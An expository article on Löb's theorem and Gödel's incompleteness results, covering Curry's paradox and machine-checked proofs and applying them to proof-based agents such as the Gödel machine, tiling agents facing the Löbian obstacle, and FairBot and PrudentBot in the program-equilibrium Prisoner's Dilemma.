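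Hilbert hoped to prove the consistency of strong theories, such as the set theory that can formalise most of mathematics, within a much weaker theory about finite strings of symbols. Gödel's theorem defeats this plan, because a consistent strong theory cannot prove its own consistency, and a weaker theory cannot prove anything the stronger one cannot. A stronger theory may prove the consistency of a weaker one, but this would hardly reassure someone who already doubts the weaker one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the theorem concerns only derivability within a given theory, and that mathematicians have a convincing argument for the consistency of many theories. Adding ¬□⊥ to a theory as an axiom produces a larger theory with its own consistency sentence, which it cannot prove if it is consistent.

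Changing the definition of provability can avoid the theorem without showing that a theory is consistent. *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) describes a definition that goes back to Andrzej Mostowski in 1965, in which a sentence is M-provable if it is provable and is not the sentence ⊥. If PA is consistent, the same sentences are provable and M-provable. PA proves that ⊥ is not M-provable, since the definition excludes it, but this gives no reassurance because it would also be true of an inconsistent theory. M-provability violates the distribution condition, because a theory might prove both P and P → ⊥, and ⊥ would still not be M-provable.

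### Henkin's question

Gödel's sentence G is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin considered a sentence H that expresses its own provability, so that H ↔ □H. He asked in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* whether H is provable or whether the theory can neither prove nor refute it. The equivalence seems compatible with both answers, since H is true if it is provable and false if it isn't. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, suggest why Henkin did not ask whether H is refutable. A theory that refuted H would also prove ¬□H, and so its own consistency.

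Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. He counted a formula as expressing provability if the theory proves it of exactly the provable sentences, and he showed that some of these formulas make Henkin's sentence provable while others make it refutable. Henkin suggested simpler examples. One replaces "x is provable" with "x is provable or x = q", where q is the code number of the sentence obtained by substituting q for x. That sentence is provable because one of its alternatives is q = q. Another uses "x is provable and x ≠ q", with q chosen in the same way, and the resulting sentence is refutable because it requires q ≠ q.

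Henkin rejected formulas of this kind in a 1954 review of Kreisel's paper. He argued that "provable or equal to q" expresses a different proposition from "provable", even if the two apply to the same sentences. He still wanted an answer for the ordinary formula, which expresses that some number codes a proof. A year later, Löb proved that H is provable in that case. His first draft dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a referee suggested the more general result now called Löb's theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

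Löb's proof works for every formula that satisfies the three conditions, so he did not have to decide exactly which formulas express provability. It was enough that the reasonable candidates satisfy the conditions. Some unreasonable ones also satisfy them, but this does not affect the theorem. Halbach and Visser mention x = x, which is true of every number and would make every sentence "provable".

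### Löb's theorem and its proof

Löb's theorem is that if a theory proves □P → P, it proves P. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P".

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S ↔ (□S → P) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(S → (□S → P)) | from line 1, by necessitation |
| 3 | □S → □(□S → P) | from line 2, by distribution |
| 4 | □S → (□□S → □P) | from line 3, by distribution |
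| 5 | □S → □□S | internal necessitation |
| 6 | □S → □P | from lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □P → P | the assumption of the theorem |
| 8 | □S → P | from lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | S | from lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □S | from line 9, by necessitation |
| 11 | P | from lines 8 and 10, by modus ponens |

Lines 1 to 6 hold for any P and show that if S is provable, so is P. The proof uses the assumption only at line 7, to get line 8, "if S is provable, then P." S is equivalent to this conditional, so S is a theorem. The theory can then prove that S is provable, and P follows by line 8.

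The assumption □P → P has to be a theorem, not just true, because necessitation at line 10 applies only to theorems. Löb also showed that PA can prove his result about itself, in the form □(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem settles Henkin's question. A theory that proves H ↔ □H also proves □H → H, so by the theorem it proves H.

The theorem is surprising because □P → P looks like a very weak claim. If PA is sound, every sentence of this form is true. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A mathematician who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" without knowing anything about primes. But PA can prove this conditional only if it proves the conjecture itself, in which case the conditional follows trivially. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* contrasts this with the logic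 of knowledge, in which "if someone knows P, then P" is usually a basic principle.

### The collapse of self-trust

Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem when P is ⊥. The sentence ¬□⊥, which expresses the theory's consistency, is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it proves ⊥. The sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem is then equivalent to □S → ⊥, or ¬□S, which makes it Gödel's sentence G.

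If a theory proves its own soundness, in the sense that it proves □P → P for every sentence P, then by Löb's theorem it proves every P, so it explodes. Gödel had seen in 1933 that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can prove all these conditionals, since proving the one for 0 ≠ 0 would amount to proving the theory's own consistency. By Löb's theorem, the ones it can prove are exactly those in which P is already a theorem.

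Limiting self-trust to sentences that seem harmless fails for the same reason. Suppose a programmer adds the axiom "if this theory proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", where "this theory" includes the new axiom. The diagonal lemma allows this self-reference. The enlarged theory then proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines that have nothing to do with numbers. A similar axiom would prove the conjecture's negation, and adding both would make the theory inconsistent.

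A theory can prove that the theorems of a weaker theory are true. For example, standard set theory proves, for every arithmetical sentence P, that if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves P, then P is true. It cannot prove this about its own theorems, which creates a difficulty for an agent that has to approve a successor that uses the same theory.

### Curry's paradox

The American logician Haskell Curry published a paradox in 1942 that follows the same pattern without arithmetic. Let C be the sentence "if C is true, then Q", where Q is any claim. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* takes Q to be the claim that Santa Claus exists.

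1. Suppose that C is true.
2. Then things are as C describes them: if C is true, then Q.
3. From steps 1 and 2, Q follows by modus ponens.
4. By conditional proof, if C is true, then Q.
5. Step 4 is the sentence C, so C is true.
6. From steps 4 and 5, Q follows by modus ponens.

Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" in Curry's argument. That argument uses the step from "C is true" to C, but a theory has no general rule leading from □P to P. By Löb's theorem, if a theory proves that □P implies P for a particular sentence P, then it proves P. Curry's paradox does not arise in PA because PA's language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

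Russell's paradox about sets also has a version of this kind. Russell's set contains everything that satisfies "x is not a member of x". If the condition is instead "if x is a member of x, then Q", the steps above prove Q.

None of the six steps uses "not" or ⊥, so changing only a logic's rules for negation does not block the argument. Johansson's minimal logic drops explosion but keeps modus ponens and conditional proof, so it proves every sentence if given an unrestricted rule for truth or for forming sets. The Logic of Paradox blocks the argument at step 3, but only because its material conditional does not satisfy modus ponens. Adding a second conditional that does can bring the paradox back. Another remedy is to limit how often an argument may use a supposition, since Curry's argument uses "C is true" twice, once to obtain the conditional in step 2 and again to apply it in step 3.

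Löb's theorem does not depend on negation either. A computer-checked proof called *Löb's Theorem* derives it from proofs of Gödel's theorems by replacing negation throughout with "implies φ", where φ is the sentence to be proved. The theorem still applies to a theory with a weaker negation, provided that the theory keeps the usual rules for "if", has the diagonal lemma, and satisfies the three conditions. If such a theory proved "if φ is provable, then φ" for every sentence φ, it would prove every sentence without first deriving a contradiction.

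### A consistent theory that proves □⊥

The theory PA* described earlier is PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, written □⊥, where □ still stands for provability in PA. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so PA* is also consistent.

PA* proves □⊥ → □P for every P, so with the new axiom it proves □P for every P. It therefore proves that PA proves that 0 = 1, that 7 is even, and that each action leads to each utility. But PA* does not prove these sentences themselves, and it proves 0 ≠ 1, just as PA does. To derive ⊥ from □⊥, it would need □⊥ → ⊥, which it refutes because it proves □⊥ and refutes ⊥.

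A theory that proves a contradiction is therefore in a different position from one that proves that a contradiction is provable. In the following table, □ stands for provability in the theory under discussion. (PA* belongs in the second row, since it also proves its own inconsistency.)

| If a theory proves | then it also proves | Can it be consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| ⊥ | every sentence P | no |
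| □⊥ | □P for every sentence P | yes, but it is unsound |
| □⊥ → ⊥ | every sentence P, by Löb's theorem | no |

A theory that satisfies the conditions of Gödel's theorem is inconsistent if it proves its own consistency, but it may be consistent even if it proves its own inconsistency.

PA* is not 1-consistent. Roughly, a theory is 1-consistent if, whenever it proves that a number with some checkable property exists, such a number does exist. The sentence □⊥ asserts that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and if PA is consistent, there is no such number. If PA is 1-consistent, it does not prove □⊥, so it can neither prove nor refute its own consistency.

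Halbach and Visser use the same theory against Kreisel's test for formulas that express provability. A formula passes the test only if the theory proves "P is provable" only when P is provable. Since PA* proves its own inconsistency, it proves that every sentence is provable in PA*, including those it does not prove. The ordinary provability formula for PA* therefore fails the test, although its meaning is as clear as the meaning of the formula for PA.

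An agent that used PA* would not find a proof of every conditional about its actions, and it could compare those actions well in many situations. The comparison would go wrong where the outcome depends on whether PA is consistent, or on what a search through the proofs of PA will find. The agent would expect every such search to succeed.

### Machine-checked proofs

Proof assistants are programs that check each step of a proof written in a formal language. Natarajan Shankar used one to check Gödel's first theorem in 1986, and several others have since done the same. The second theorem is harder to check because it requires proving distribution and internal necessitation. Lawrence Paulson completed a proof of both theorems in 2015 with the assistant Isabelle, using a theory of finite sets in place of PA.

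Bailitis (2024), in *Löb's Theorem*, extended Paulson's work to Löb's theorem. The proof follows the steps in the table above and takes the three conditions from Paulson's results instead of assuming them. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, a June 2025 talk in Glasgow, put the proof at about 100 lines, 60 for the theorem and 40 for preliminary facts.

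The talk was mainly about whether a different method could avoid the tedious coding of proofs as numbers. Kirst and Benjamin Peters had done this for Gödel's first theorem in 2023, using the proof assistant Rocq, formerly called Coq. They adopted as an axiom a version of Church's thesis under which PA can represent every function on the natural numbers definable in Rocq's logic. The axiom gives a formula that PA proves of a sentence exactly when that sentence is provable, so nobody has to construct the formula by hand.

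Bailitis and colleagues found that the axiom is too weak for Löb's theorem. It yields the diagonal lemma and the first incompleteness theorem, but it guarantees only facts about particular numbers. For the function that adds 1, it ensures that PA can prove the right result for each particular number, but not that PA can prove the general statement about all numbers. Distribution and internal necessitation are general statements about all proofs. Mostowski's formula, for example, picks out exactly the provable sentences but violates distribution.

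Their Rocq proof of Löb's theorem therefore assumes the three conditions and the version of Church's thesis. To avoid having to assume the three conditions, they began to construct a provability formula in an extension of PA with built-in list operations. They checked that the formula satisfies necessitation and distribution, the latter in about 400 lines of code, and left internal necessitation for future work.

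## Agents that trust a proof system, 2003 to 2026

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a machine that would act on proofs itself, whereas proof assistants check proofs and leave people to decide what to do with the results. The machine would replace its own program as soon as it had proved that the replacement was an improvement. About ten years later, other researchers specified agents that build a successor only after proving that this serves their goal, and programs that cooperate with another program only after proving that it will cooperate in return. In all these designs, an inconsistent theory would let the agent justify any action it considered.

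### The Gödel machine

The Gödel machine runs on a computer in discrete time steps. At each step the computer has a state s, a string of bits that includes the program p it is running. At the start, p has one part that interacts with the environment, which can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and another that searches for proofs. The machine aims to maximise a utility u, typically the expected sum of its rewards from the present step until it stops running.

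The proof searcher uses a theory that Schmidhuber calls A. Its axioms fall into six groups.

| Axioms | What they describe |
|---|---|
| Hardware | how the state changes from one step to the next |
| Reward | which inputs count as rewards, and what computations and actions cost |
| Environment | how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs |
| Uncertainty and strings | arithmetic, probability theory and operations on strings |
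| Initial state | the contents of memory at the first step, including p |
| Utility | the formula for u |

The searcher writes a candidate program into a part of memory called switchprog. A single bit, switchbit, determines whether the machine will run the candidate. The searcher then looks for a proof of a sentence that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem:

u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit = 0)

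In words, running the candidate at time t₁ has a higher expected utility than continuing the search. The instruction check() tests whether the last line of the current proof has this form. If it does, and there is still time before t₁, check() sets the bit to 1 and then runs the candidate, which may overwrite almost all of memory, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber's main theorem is that these rewrites are not short-sighted. Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing to search, so its utility includes the value of any better candidate the search would find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching to the present candidate is better than continuing to search. The theorem assumes that A is consistent, but Schmidhuber's argument also requires that A prove no false target theorems, because it relies on the machine being unable to prove that switching is better when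 continuing to search is better. With a mistaken environment axiom, for example that pressing a certain lever always brings a reward, A could be consistent and still prove the target theorem for a harmful rewrite.

If A is inconsistent, the machine can certify any rewrite. Suppose A proves both P and not-P, and let Q be the target theorem for some t₁ far enough in the future. The proof searcher can then do the following:

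1. Copy any non-empty string of bits into switchprog.
2. Derive P and not-P, and from them Q by explosion.
3. Call check().

The last line of the proof is a target theorem, so the machine runs the string. The same proof works for every string, because Q refers to the candidate only as part of the state of memory. A also proves that running the string would be worse than waiting, but check() doesn't test for that.

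The order of the search determines which string the machine runs. The searcher tests short programs that generate proofs, giving each a share of running time that shrinks exponentially with its length. A program that derives the contradiction and leaves a few arbitrary bits in switchprog is shorter than one that also constructs a useful replacement, so the machine would probably run something useless. If the contradiction is hard to reach, the machine may first find some good rewrites by ordinary proofs, and this early success would not reveal the contradiction.

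Schmidhuber noticed that an instruction called state2theorem could introduce a contradiction. It reads part of memory and adds the contents to the proof as a theorem. If the bits change during the reading, the new theorem may conflict with what the hardware axioms imply, so the instruction first checks whether the bits might change. This check does not cover memory faults. If the axioms describe hardware that never fails and imply that a certain bit is 0, but a fault has changed it to 1, the machine can prove both values, and therefore 0 = 1.

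Even with a sound theory, the machine has trouble justifying changes to its own proof searcher. Schmidhuber counts it as a strength that a proof of the target theorem covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, but this requires the machine to prove something about rewrites it has not yet found. He suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. However, unless the time saved has some other use, a faster search is an improvement only if the rewrites it finds are good. The machine can prove that any rewrite it carries out will first have been proved useful in A. To conclude that the rewrite will be useful, it also needs to prove that if A proves the rewrite useful, then the rewrite is useful. By Löb's theorem, A can prove a conditional of this form only for sentences it already proves.

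### Successors that use the same theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in a 2013 paper on "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the draft, Yudkowsky credited two workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, with refining the work. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, states the rule that an agent with theory S takes an action a only if it has found a proof in S of a → G, where a also stands for the sentence "the agent takes action a" and G for the sentence "the agent's goal is achieved".

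Suppose the action is to build a successor that uses the same theory and rule. The parent has to prove that whatever the successor does will achieve G. Let b be the sentence that the successor takes a particular action.

| Line | Sentence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | b → □(b → G) | provable from the successor's code |
| 2 | □(b → G) → (b → G) | the trust the parent needs |
| 3 | b → G | from lines 1 and 2 |

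By Löb's theorem, S proves line 2 only if it already proves line 3. The parent would therefore have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take would achieve the goal. It could do this for a successor with a few simple options, but a more capable successor is built to find actions the parent has not thought of. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the general problem as reasoning reliably about future versions of an agent that are far more intelligent than the present one. The failure at line 2 is called the Löbian obstacle.

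A parent can justify line 2 if its theory is stronger than the successor's. Suppose the successor uses PA, and the parent uses PA plus the axiom "if PA proves P, then P" for every sentence P. Line 2 then refers to provability in PA, so it is one of the parent's axioms. But the parent's theory also proves that PA is consistent, by taking ⊥ for P. If the parent could show that the successor's theory contained everything in its own, it would have proved its own theory consistent, which by Gödel's second theorem only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do. So the successor's theory must be weaker, and the successor can vouch only for agents with a weaker theory still. A chain that starts with n layers of such axioms on top of PA reaches plain PA after n generations, and the agent there cannot approve another PA agent in this way.

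If S is inconsistent, it proves a → G for every action a, so the agent takes whichever action it first finds a proof for. It would approve any successor, including one that ignores proofs. An inconsistency in a successor's weaker theory also makes the parent's theory inconsistent. If the successor's theory proves ⊥, the parent's theory can verify that proof, so it proves "the successor's theory proves ⊥". The parent's trust axioms then give ⊥.

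In a consistent theory, the rule avoids vacuous conditionals. Fallenstein explains that the agent relies only on a conditional about the action it takes, so the premise is true. If the agent compares an action with a built-in fallback, it also needs a conditional about the option it rejects, and that conditional can be vacuous.

### What the remedies give up

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found that naive approaches either prevent the agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites of itself or permit incorrect reasoning that lets it put off an important task forever. They call the second failure the procrastination paradox.

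Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button on some day, and some rule gets around Löb's theorem and lets each agent rely on its successor's proofs. Today's agent can press the button or leave it to tomorrow's agent. Tomorrow's agent will act only on a proof that its action leads to the button being pressed, so today's agent can prove that waiting achieves the goal, and the rule permits it to wait. Every later agent can reason the same way, so perhaps nobody ever presses the button, although each agent has proved that somebody will. In that case the theory is unsound, but it may be consistent. Like PA*, it proves that a number with a certain property exists (here, the day on which someone presses the button) when there is no such number.

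An agent can also avoid the obstacle by proving less. It can show from its successor's code that the successor will act only on proofs in S and will build only agents with the same restriction. This doesn't require trusting S, but it shows only that the later agents will follow the rule, not that they will achieve the goal. The rule also bars them from switching to a better theory. If S is inconsistent, every statement is provable in S, so the rule permits any action.

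According to *escaping the loebian obstacle*, an agent doesn't need to prove that its theory is sound, because any agent that uses a theory must already believe, outside the theory, that its theorems are true. This belief applies equally to proofs from other agents. The approach works well for a proof the agent already has, which it could check and adopt anyway. A parent agent, however, has to reason about proofs that nobody has found yet. If it uses the outside belief as a premise, it is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory. A successor that can reason equally well needs that stronger theory too, so the obstacle returns.

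*A simple model of the loebstacle* shows why agents that all use PA have difficulty. Each agent in a sequence can continue, quit or take a destructive action labelled "Explode". It goes through pairs of actions and utilities, from the highest utility down, and takes the first action that PA proves to be worth at least the stated utility. Sensible agents would continue indefinitely. Suppose the next agent will check whether PA proves that "Explode" is worth more than it really is. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove this false claim, and the next agent would act on it. The current agent must rule this out before it approves continuing, but a consistent PA cannot prove that any sentence is unprovable. The agent needs another argument, such as a proof that its successor's search will stop at a good action before it reaches the bad one.

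More recent work replaces proof with probability. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out in 2013 that the obstacle from Löb's theorem does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. The theorem concerns what a theory proves outright. An agent that maximises expected utility can act on a high probability that its successor will choose well, though it gives up the certainty that a proof was supposed to provide. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties over time. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy in advance instead of revising its plans after each observation.

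In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes that when a running program can change the rules of its programming language, each change should carry a proof, so that one can still establish properties of the whole system. Amin suggests that this could be a new way to organise self-improving systems. The proposal has the same weakness as the Gödel machine if the logic of the proofs is inconsistent, since every change would then have a proof.

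### Belief and knowledge in place of proof

Philosophers and computer scientists often describe an agent by axioms for what it believes or knows, without specifying a program. Raymond Smullyan pointed out in 1986 that a logician who believes sentences closely resembles a theory that proves them, so Löb's theorem may apply to beliefs too. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, examines which standard axioms can still be used if it does.

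Let BP mean that the agent believes P. Löb's theorem can be proved for B if the agent can form self-referential sentences, believes every theorem of the logic, has beliefs that obey the distribution condition, and believes that it believes P whenever it believes P (positive introspection). The standard logic of belief, KD45, meets all of these conditions except self-reference, which Ahrenbach thinks any model of a human-like agent must allow. KD45 also has an axiom of Belief Consistency, that an agent that believes P does not believe not-P. From this, one can derive that the agent does not believe ⊥.

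| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ¬B⊥ | Belief Consistency |
| 2 | B⊥ → ⊥ | from line 1 |
| 3 | B(B⊥ → ⊥) | from line 2, by necessitation |
| 4 | B(B⊥ → ⊥) → B⊥ | Löb's theorem for B |
| 5 | B⊥ | from lines 3 and 4 |

Lines 1 and 5 contradict each other. Line 2 is a vacuous conditional. The argument is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem with belief in place of provability. If an agent described by these axioms is certain that its beliefs are consistent, the description is inconsistent.

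Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection and keep Belief Consistency. His first logic retains the distribution conditions for belief and knowledge, the principle that knowledge entails belief, and the Truth axiom, KP → P, where KP means that the agent knows P. It also keeps necessitation for knowledge, so the agent knows every theorem. Under a new axiom, Reasonable Belief, an agent that believes P does not believe that it fails to know P. His second logic weakens this to Supported Belief, under which an agent that believes P does not know that it fails to know P. He also omits negative introspection, the principle that an agent that lacks a belief believes that it lacks it, because including it would bring back positive introspection.

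Dropping positive introspection blocks the proof of Löb's theorem, but it doesn't make these logics consistent if they allow self-reference. Self-reference allows a sentence L that is equivalent to "if the agent knows L, then P", where P is any sentence.

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (KL → P) | self-reference |
| 2 | KL → L | Truth |
| 3 | KL → P | from lines 1 and 2 |
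| 4 | L | from lines 1 and 3 |
| 5 | KL | from line 4, by necessitation |
| 6 | P | from lines 3 and 5 |

This is Curry's paradox with "known" in place of "true". It doesn't use introspection or even distribution. Ahrenbach's logics meet his definition of safety, which requires only that one of the conditions for Löb's theorem fail. His soundness and completeness results don't cover this case because they concern the logics without a sentence like L. To keep self-reference, he would have to give up Truth or restrict necessitation for knowledge. He considers giving up Truth but decides against it because philosophers have almost always held that one can know only what is true.

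### FairBot

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Starting in the 1980s, game theorists considered a version in which the players are programs that can read each other's source code. J. V. Howard, Preston McAfee and later Moshe Tennenholtz each described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Other programs can't exploit it, but it defects even against a program that works the same way if the code is written differently.

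*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of code with a search for a proof. The paper's FairBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Like the later proof-based agents described above, FairBot has no limit on proof length.

Vladimir Slepnev, whose proof-based agent appeared in 2010, was the first to prove that two FairBots cooperate with each other. This result is not obvious, because mutual defection also seems to fit their rule. The proof does not require the two programs to be identical. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

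| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A | the first program's rule |
| 2 | □A → B | the second program's rule |
| 3 | □(A and B) → (□A and □B) | a proof of both gives a proof of each |
| 4 | □(A and B) → (A and B) | from lines 1 to 3 |
| 5 | A and B | from line 4, by Löb's theorem |

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate, so each finds its proof and cooperates. Löb's theorem prevents the successor agents from trusting their own theory, but here it supplies the proof both programs need. The programs cooperate rather than defect because they search for proofs of cooperation. They may be written in different languages and even use different theories, as long as the theories share a part strong enough for the argument. Barasz and colleagues mention that a FairBot using PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent still cooperates with one using PA plus the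 axiom that PA is consistent.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that PA is sound. DefectBot always defects, and PA can prove from its code that it defects against FairBot. If PA is inconsistent, it also proves that DefectBot cooperates with FairBot. FairBot finds that proof, cooperates and gets 0. It would cooperate with every other opponent for the same reason, including another FairBot.

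A false theorem can mislead FairBot even if its theory is consistent. Suppose an opponent cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent. A FairBot that uses the theory PA* cooperates with this opponent, because PA* proves that the opponent cooperates. If PA is consistent, the opponent defects. The same FairBot still defects against DefectBot, because PA* is consistent and proves that DefectBot defects, so it does not prove that DefectBot cooperates.

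### PrudentBot and the stronger theory

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect and get 3 instead of 2. To explain why this matters, Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate into something worse but almost certainly won't. A person with a cold has no reason to repay the virus by going out and spreading it. PrudentBot improves on FairBot by cooperating with an opponent only if both of these conditions hold:

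- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot.

The stronger theory is necessary because PA cannot rule out its own inconsistency. PA proves that FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot if PA were inconsistent. So if PA could prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it would prove its own consistency, which a consistent PA cannot do. If both tests used PA, PrudentBot would therefore defect against FairBot and, for the same reason, against other PrudentBots. PA+1 includes the premise that PA is consistent, so it proves that FairBot and PrudentBot both defect against DefectBot, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves this. The second condition is then met, and the first is met through the same circular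 reasoning as between two FairBots, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

| Opponent | FairBot, if PA is sound | PrudentBot, if PA is sound | Either one, if PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | cooperates |
| FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |

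PA+1 contains PA, so an inconsistency in PA makes both of PrudentBot's tests succeed against everyone. PA+1 could be inconsistent even if PA were consistent, if PA proved the false sentence □⊥. Every opponent would then pass the second test, and PrudentBot would follow the same rule as FairBot. It would cooperate with CooperateBot and still defect against DefectBot, though an opponent could exploit PA's false theorem as in the PA* example. Using a stronger theory for the second test therefore adds little risk. Adding further consistency axioms in the same way gives PA+2, PA+3 and so on, and Barasz and colleagues say that a much higher theory in this series would let PrudentBot cooperate with more programs without making it less safe.

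They do not claim that intelligent agents will cooperate in real dilemmas of this kind. The setting assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and even the finite versions of these programs might need impossibly long computations.

### Proof searches with a limit

A program that can run in practice must stop searching for proofs at some point. Barasz and colleagues note that one can give FairBot a maximum proof length N, and that two such programs still cooperate if N is large enough. Proving this requires a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs. The ordinary proof of Löb's theorem infers □S from a theorem S. If □ means "has a proof of at most N symbols", that step is valid only if the proof of S is short enough.

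Andrew Critch's 2016 paper "Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents" works out a bounded version of Löb's theorem in detail. Ahrenbach, whose own approach avoids Löb's theorem, presents Critch's as an alternative that uses it. In outline, the bounded theorem concerns a family of sentences P(k), such as "two FairBots with parameter k cooperate", and a limit on proof length that grows with k. Suppose the theory proves, for all sufficiently large k, that P(k) is true if it has a proof within the limit. Then the theory proves P(k) for all sufficiently large k. The limit has to grow fast enough to fit the argument itself, since a proof that mentions k has to write k down.

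If FairBot searches only proofs of at most N symbols, PA can also prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because there are finitely many such proofs and each can be checked to confirm that it doesn't show DefectBot cooperating. The obvious proof checks them one by one and is far longer than N symbols. A bounded PrudentBot could therefore, in principle, use a much higher limit for its second test instead of a stronger theory.

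The limit also gives FairBot some protection against an inconsistent theory. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction has a million lines and FairBot examines proofs of up to 10,000 lines. A few lines are enough to prove that DefectBot defects. If there were also a proof of 10,000 lines or fewer that DefectBot cooperates, the two proofs would give a contradiction in far fewer than a million lines. So no such proof exists, and FairBot defects. This reasoning requires a short proof that the opponent defects. If an opponent defects only after a very long computation, the proof that it defects may take a million lines, and the theory may also have a short proof of the false claim that it cooperates.

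## How a valid proof can make an agent choose worse, 2010 to 2012

An inconsistent theory can lead an agent to take any action, but an agent can also choose badly when its theory is consistent and every theorem it uses is true. The cause is vacuous conditionals, which are true only because their premises are false. Slepnev's 2010 agent looks for conditionals about every available action but takes only one action, so the conditionals about the other actions have false premises.

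His example was Newcomb's problem, in which taking one box (action 1) pays 1,000,000 dollars and taking both (action 2) pays 1,000. The universe program is short:

```
U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box1 + box2 if A() = 2, otherwise box2
```

The agent compares all the utilities it can prove within its limit on proof length and returns 1, so "A() = 2" is false. PA therefore proves both "if A() = 2, then U() = 5,000,000" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000". The agent chooses correctly only because it never proves the theorem about 5,000,000.

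### Why the false premises seemed harmless

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev argued that the agent cannot come across such a theorem if its theory is consistent. If it could refute "A() = 2", it could go on to prove that action 2 leads to an arbitrarily high utility. It would then take action 2, so the theory would have refuted a true statement about a computation that it can follow step by step. That would make the theory inconsistent. A reader of the post spelled out the argument in more detail, roughly as follows:

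1. Suppose the agent returns x, and let y be the other action. The highest utility it found for x is at least as high as the highest it found for y.
2. PA can follow the agent's computation, so it proves A() = x. If it also proved two different utilities for x, it would prove that U() equals both, and it would be inconsistent. So the agent found only one utility for x.
3. If the agent had found two different utilities for y, they would together refute A() = y. From that refutation it would have derived a higher utility for y than for x, which contradicts step 1.
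4. The agent therefore found exactly one utility for each action. The universe program easily yields 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so the agent returns 1.

Step 3 requires the length limit to leave room for a few more lines after the refutation. PA refutes "A() = 2", since a proof in PA can work through the agent's whole computation and show that the result is 1. But the argument implies that every such refutation is either longer than the limit or so close to it that the extra lines don't fit.

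The four steps amount to a proof that the agent returns 1, and another reader wondered why the agent could not find this proof and run into a contradiction. The agent cannot find it because the steps assume that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent. A proof in PA could instead check every proof up to the limit one by one, but it would be longer than the limit.

Vladimir Nesov's *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) calls the pair of conditionals about actions 1 and 2 a "moral argument" for action 1. One of the conditionals has to be vacuous, but the agent can't prove which, because it can't prove what it will do. The consequences of both actions therefore look to the agent like consistent descriptions of possible worlds, although one is impossible. By returning 1, the agent makes the premise "A() = 1" true, and so also makes it true that U() = 1,000,000.

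Slepnev's argument assumes that the theory is consistent and that the agent compares all the theorems it finds up to the limit. The comparison matters because a refuted action has theorems that assign it every utility, low as well as high. If a vacuous conditional makes an action look too good, the agent takes the action, which makes the premise true, so a consistent theory cannot have refuted it. If a vacuous conditional makes an action look too bad, the agent rejects the action and the premise stays false, so consistency alone does not rule out this error. A complete search prevents it by also finding the high utilities, but an agent that stops at the first utility it finds for each action can still underrate an action.

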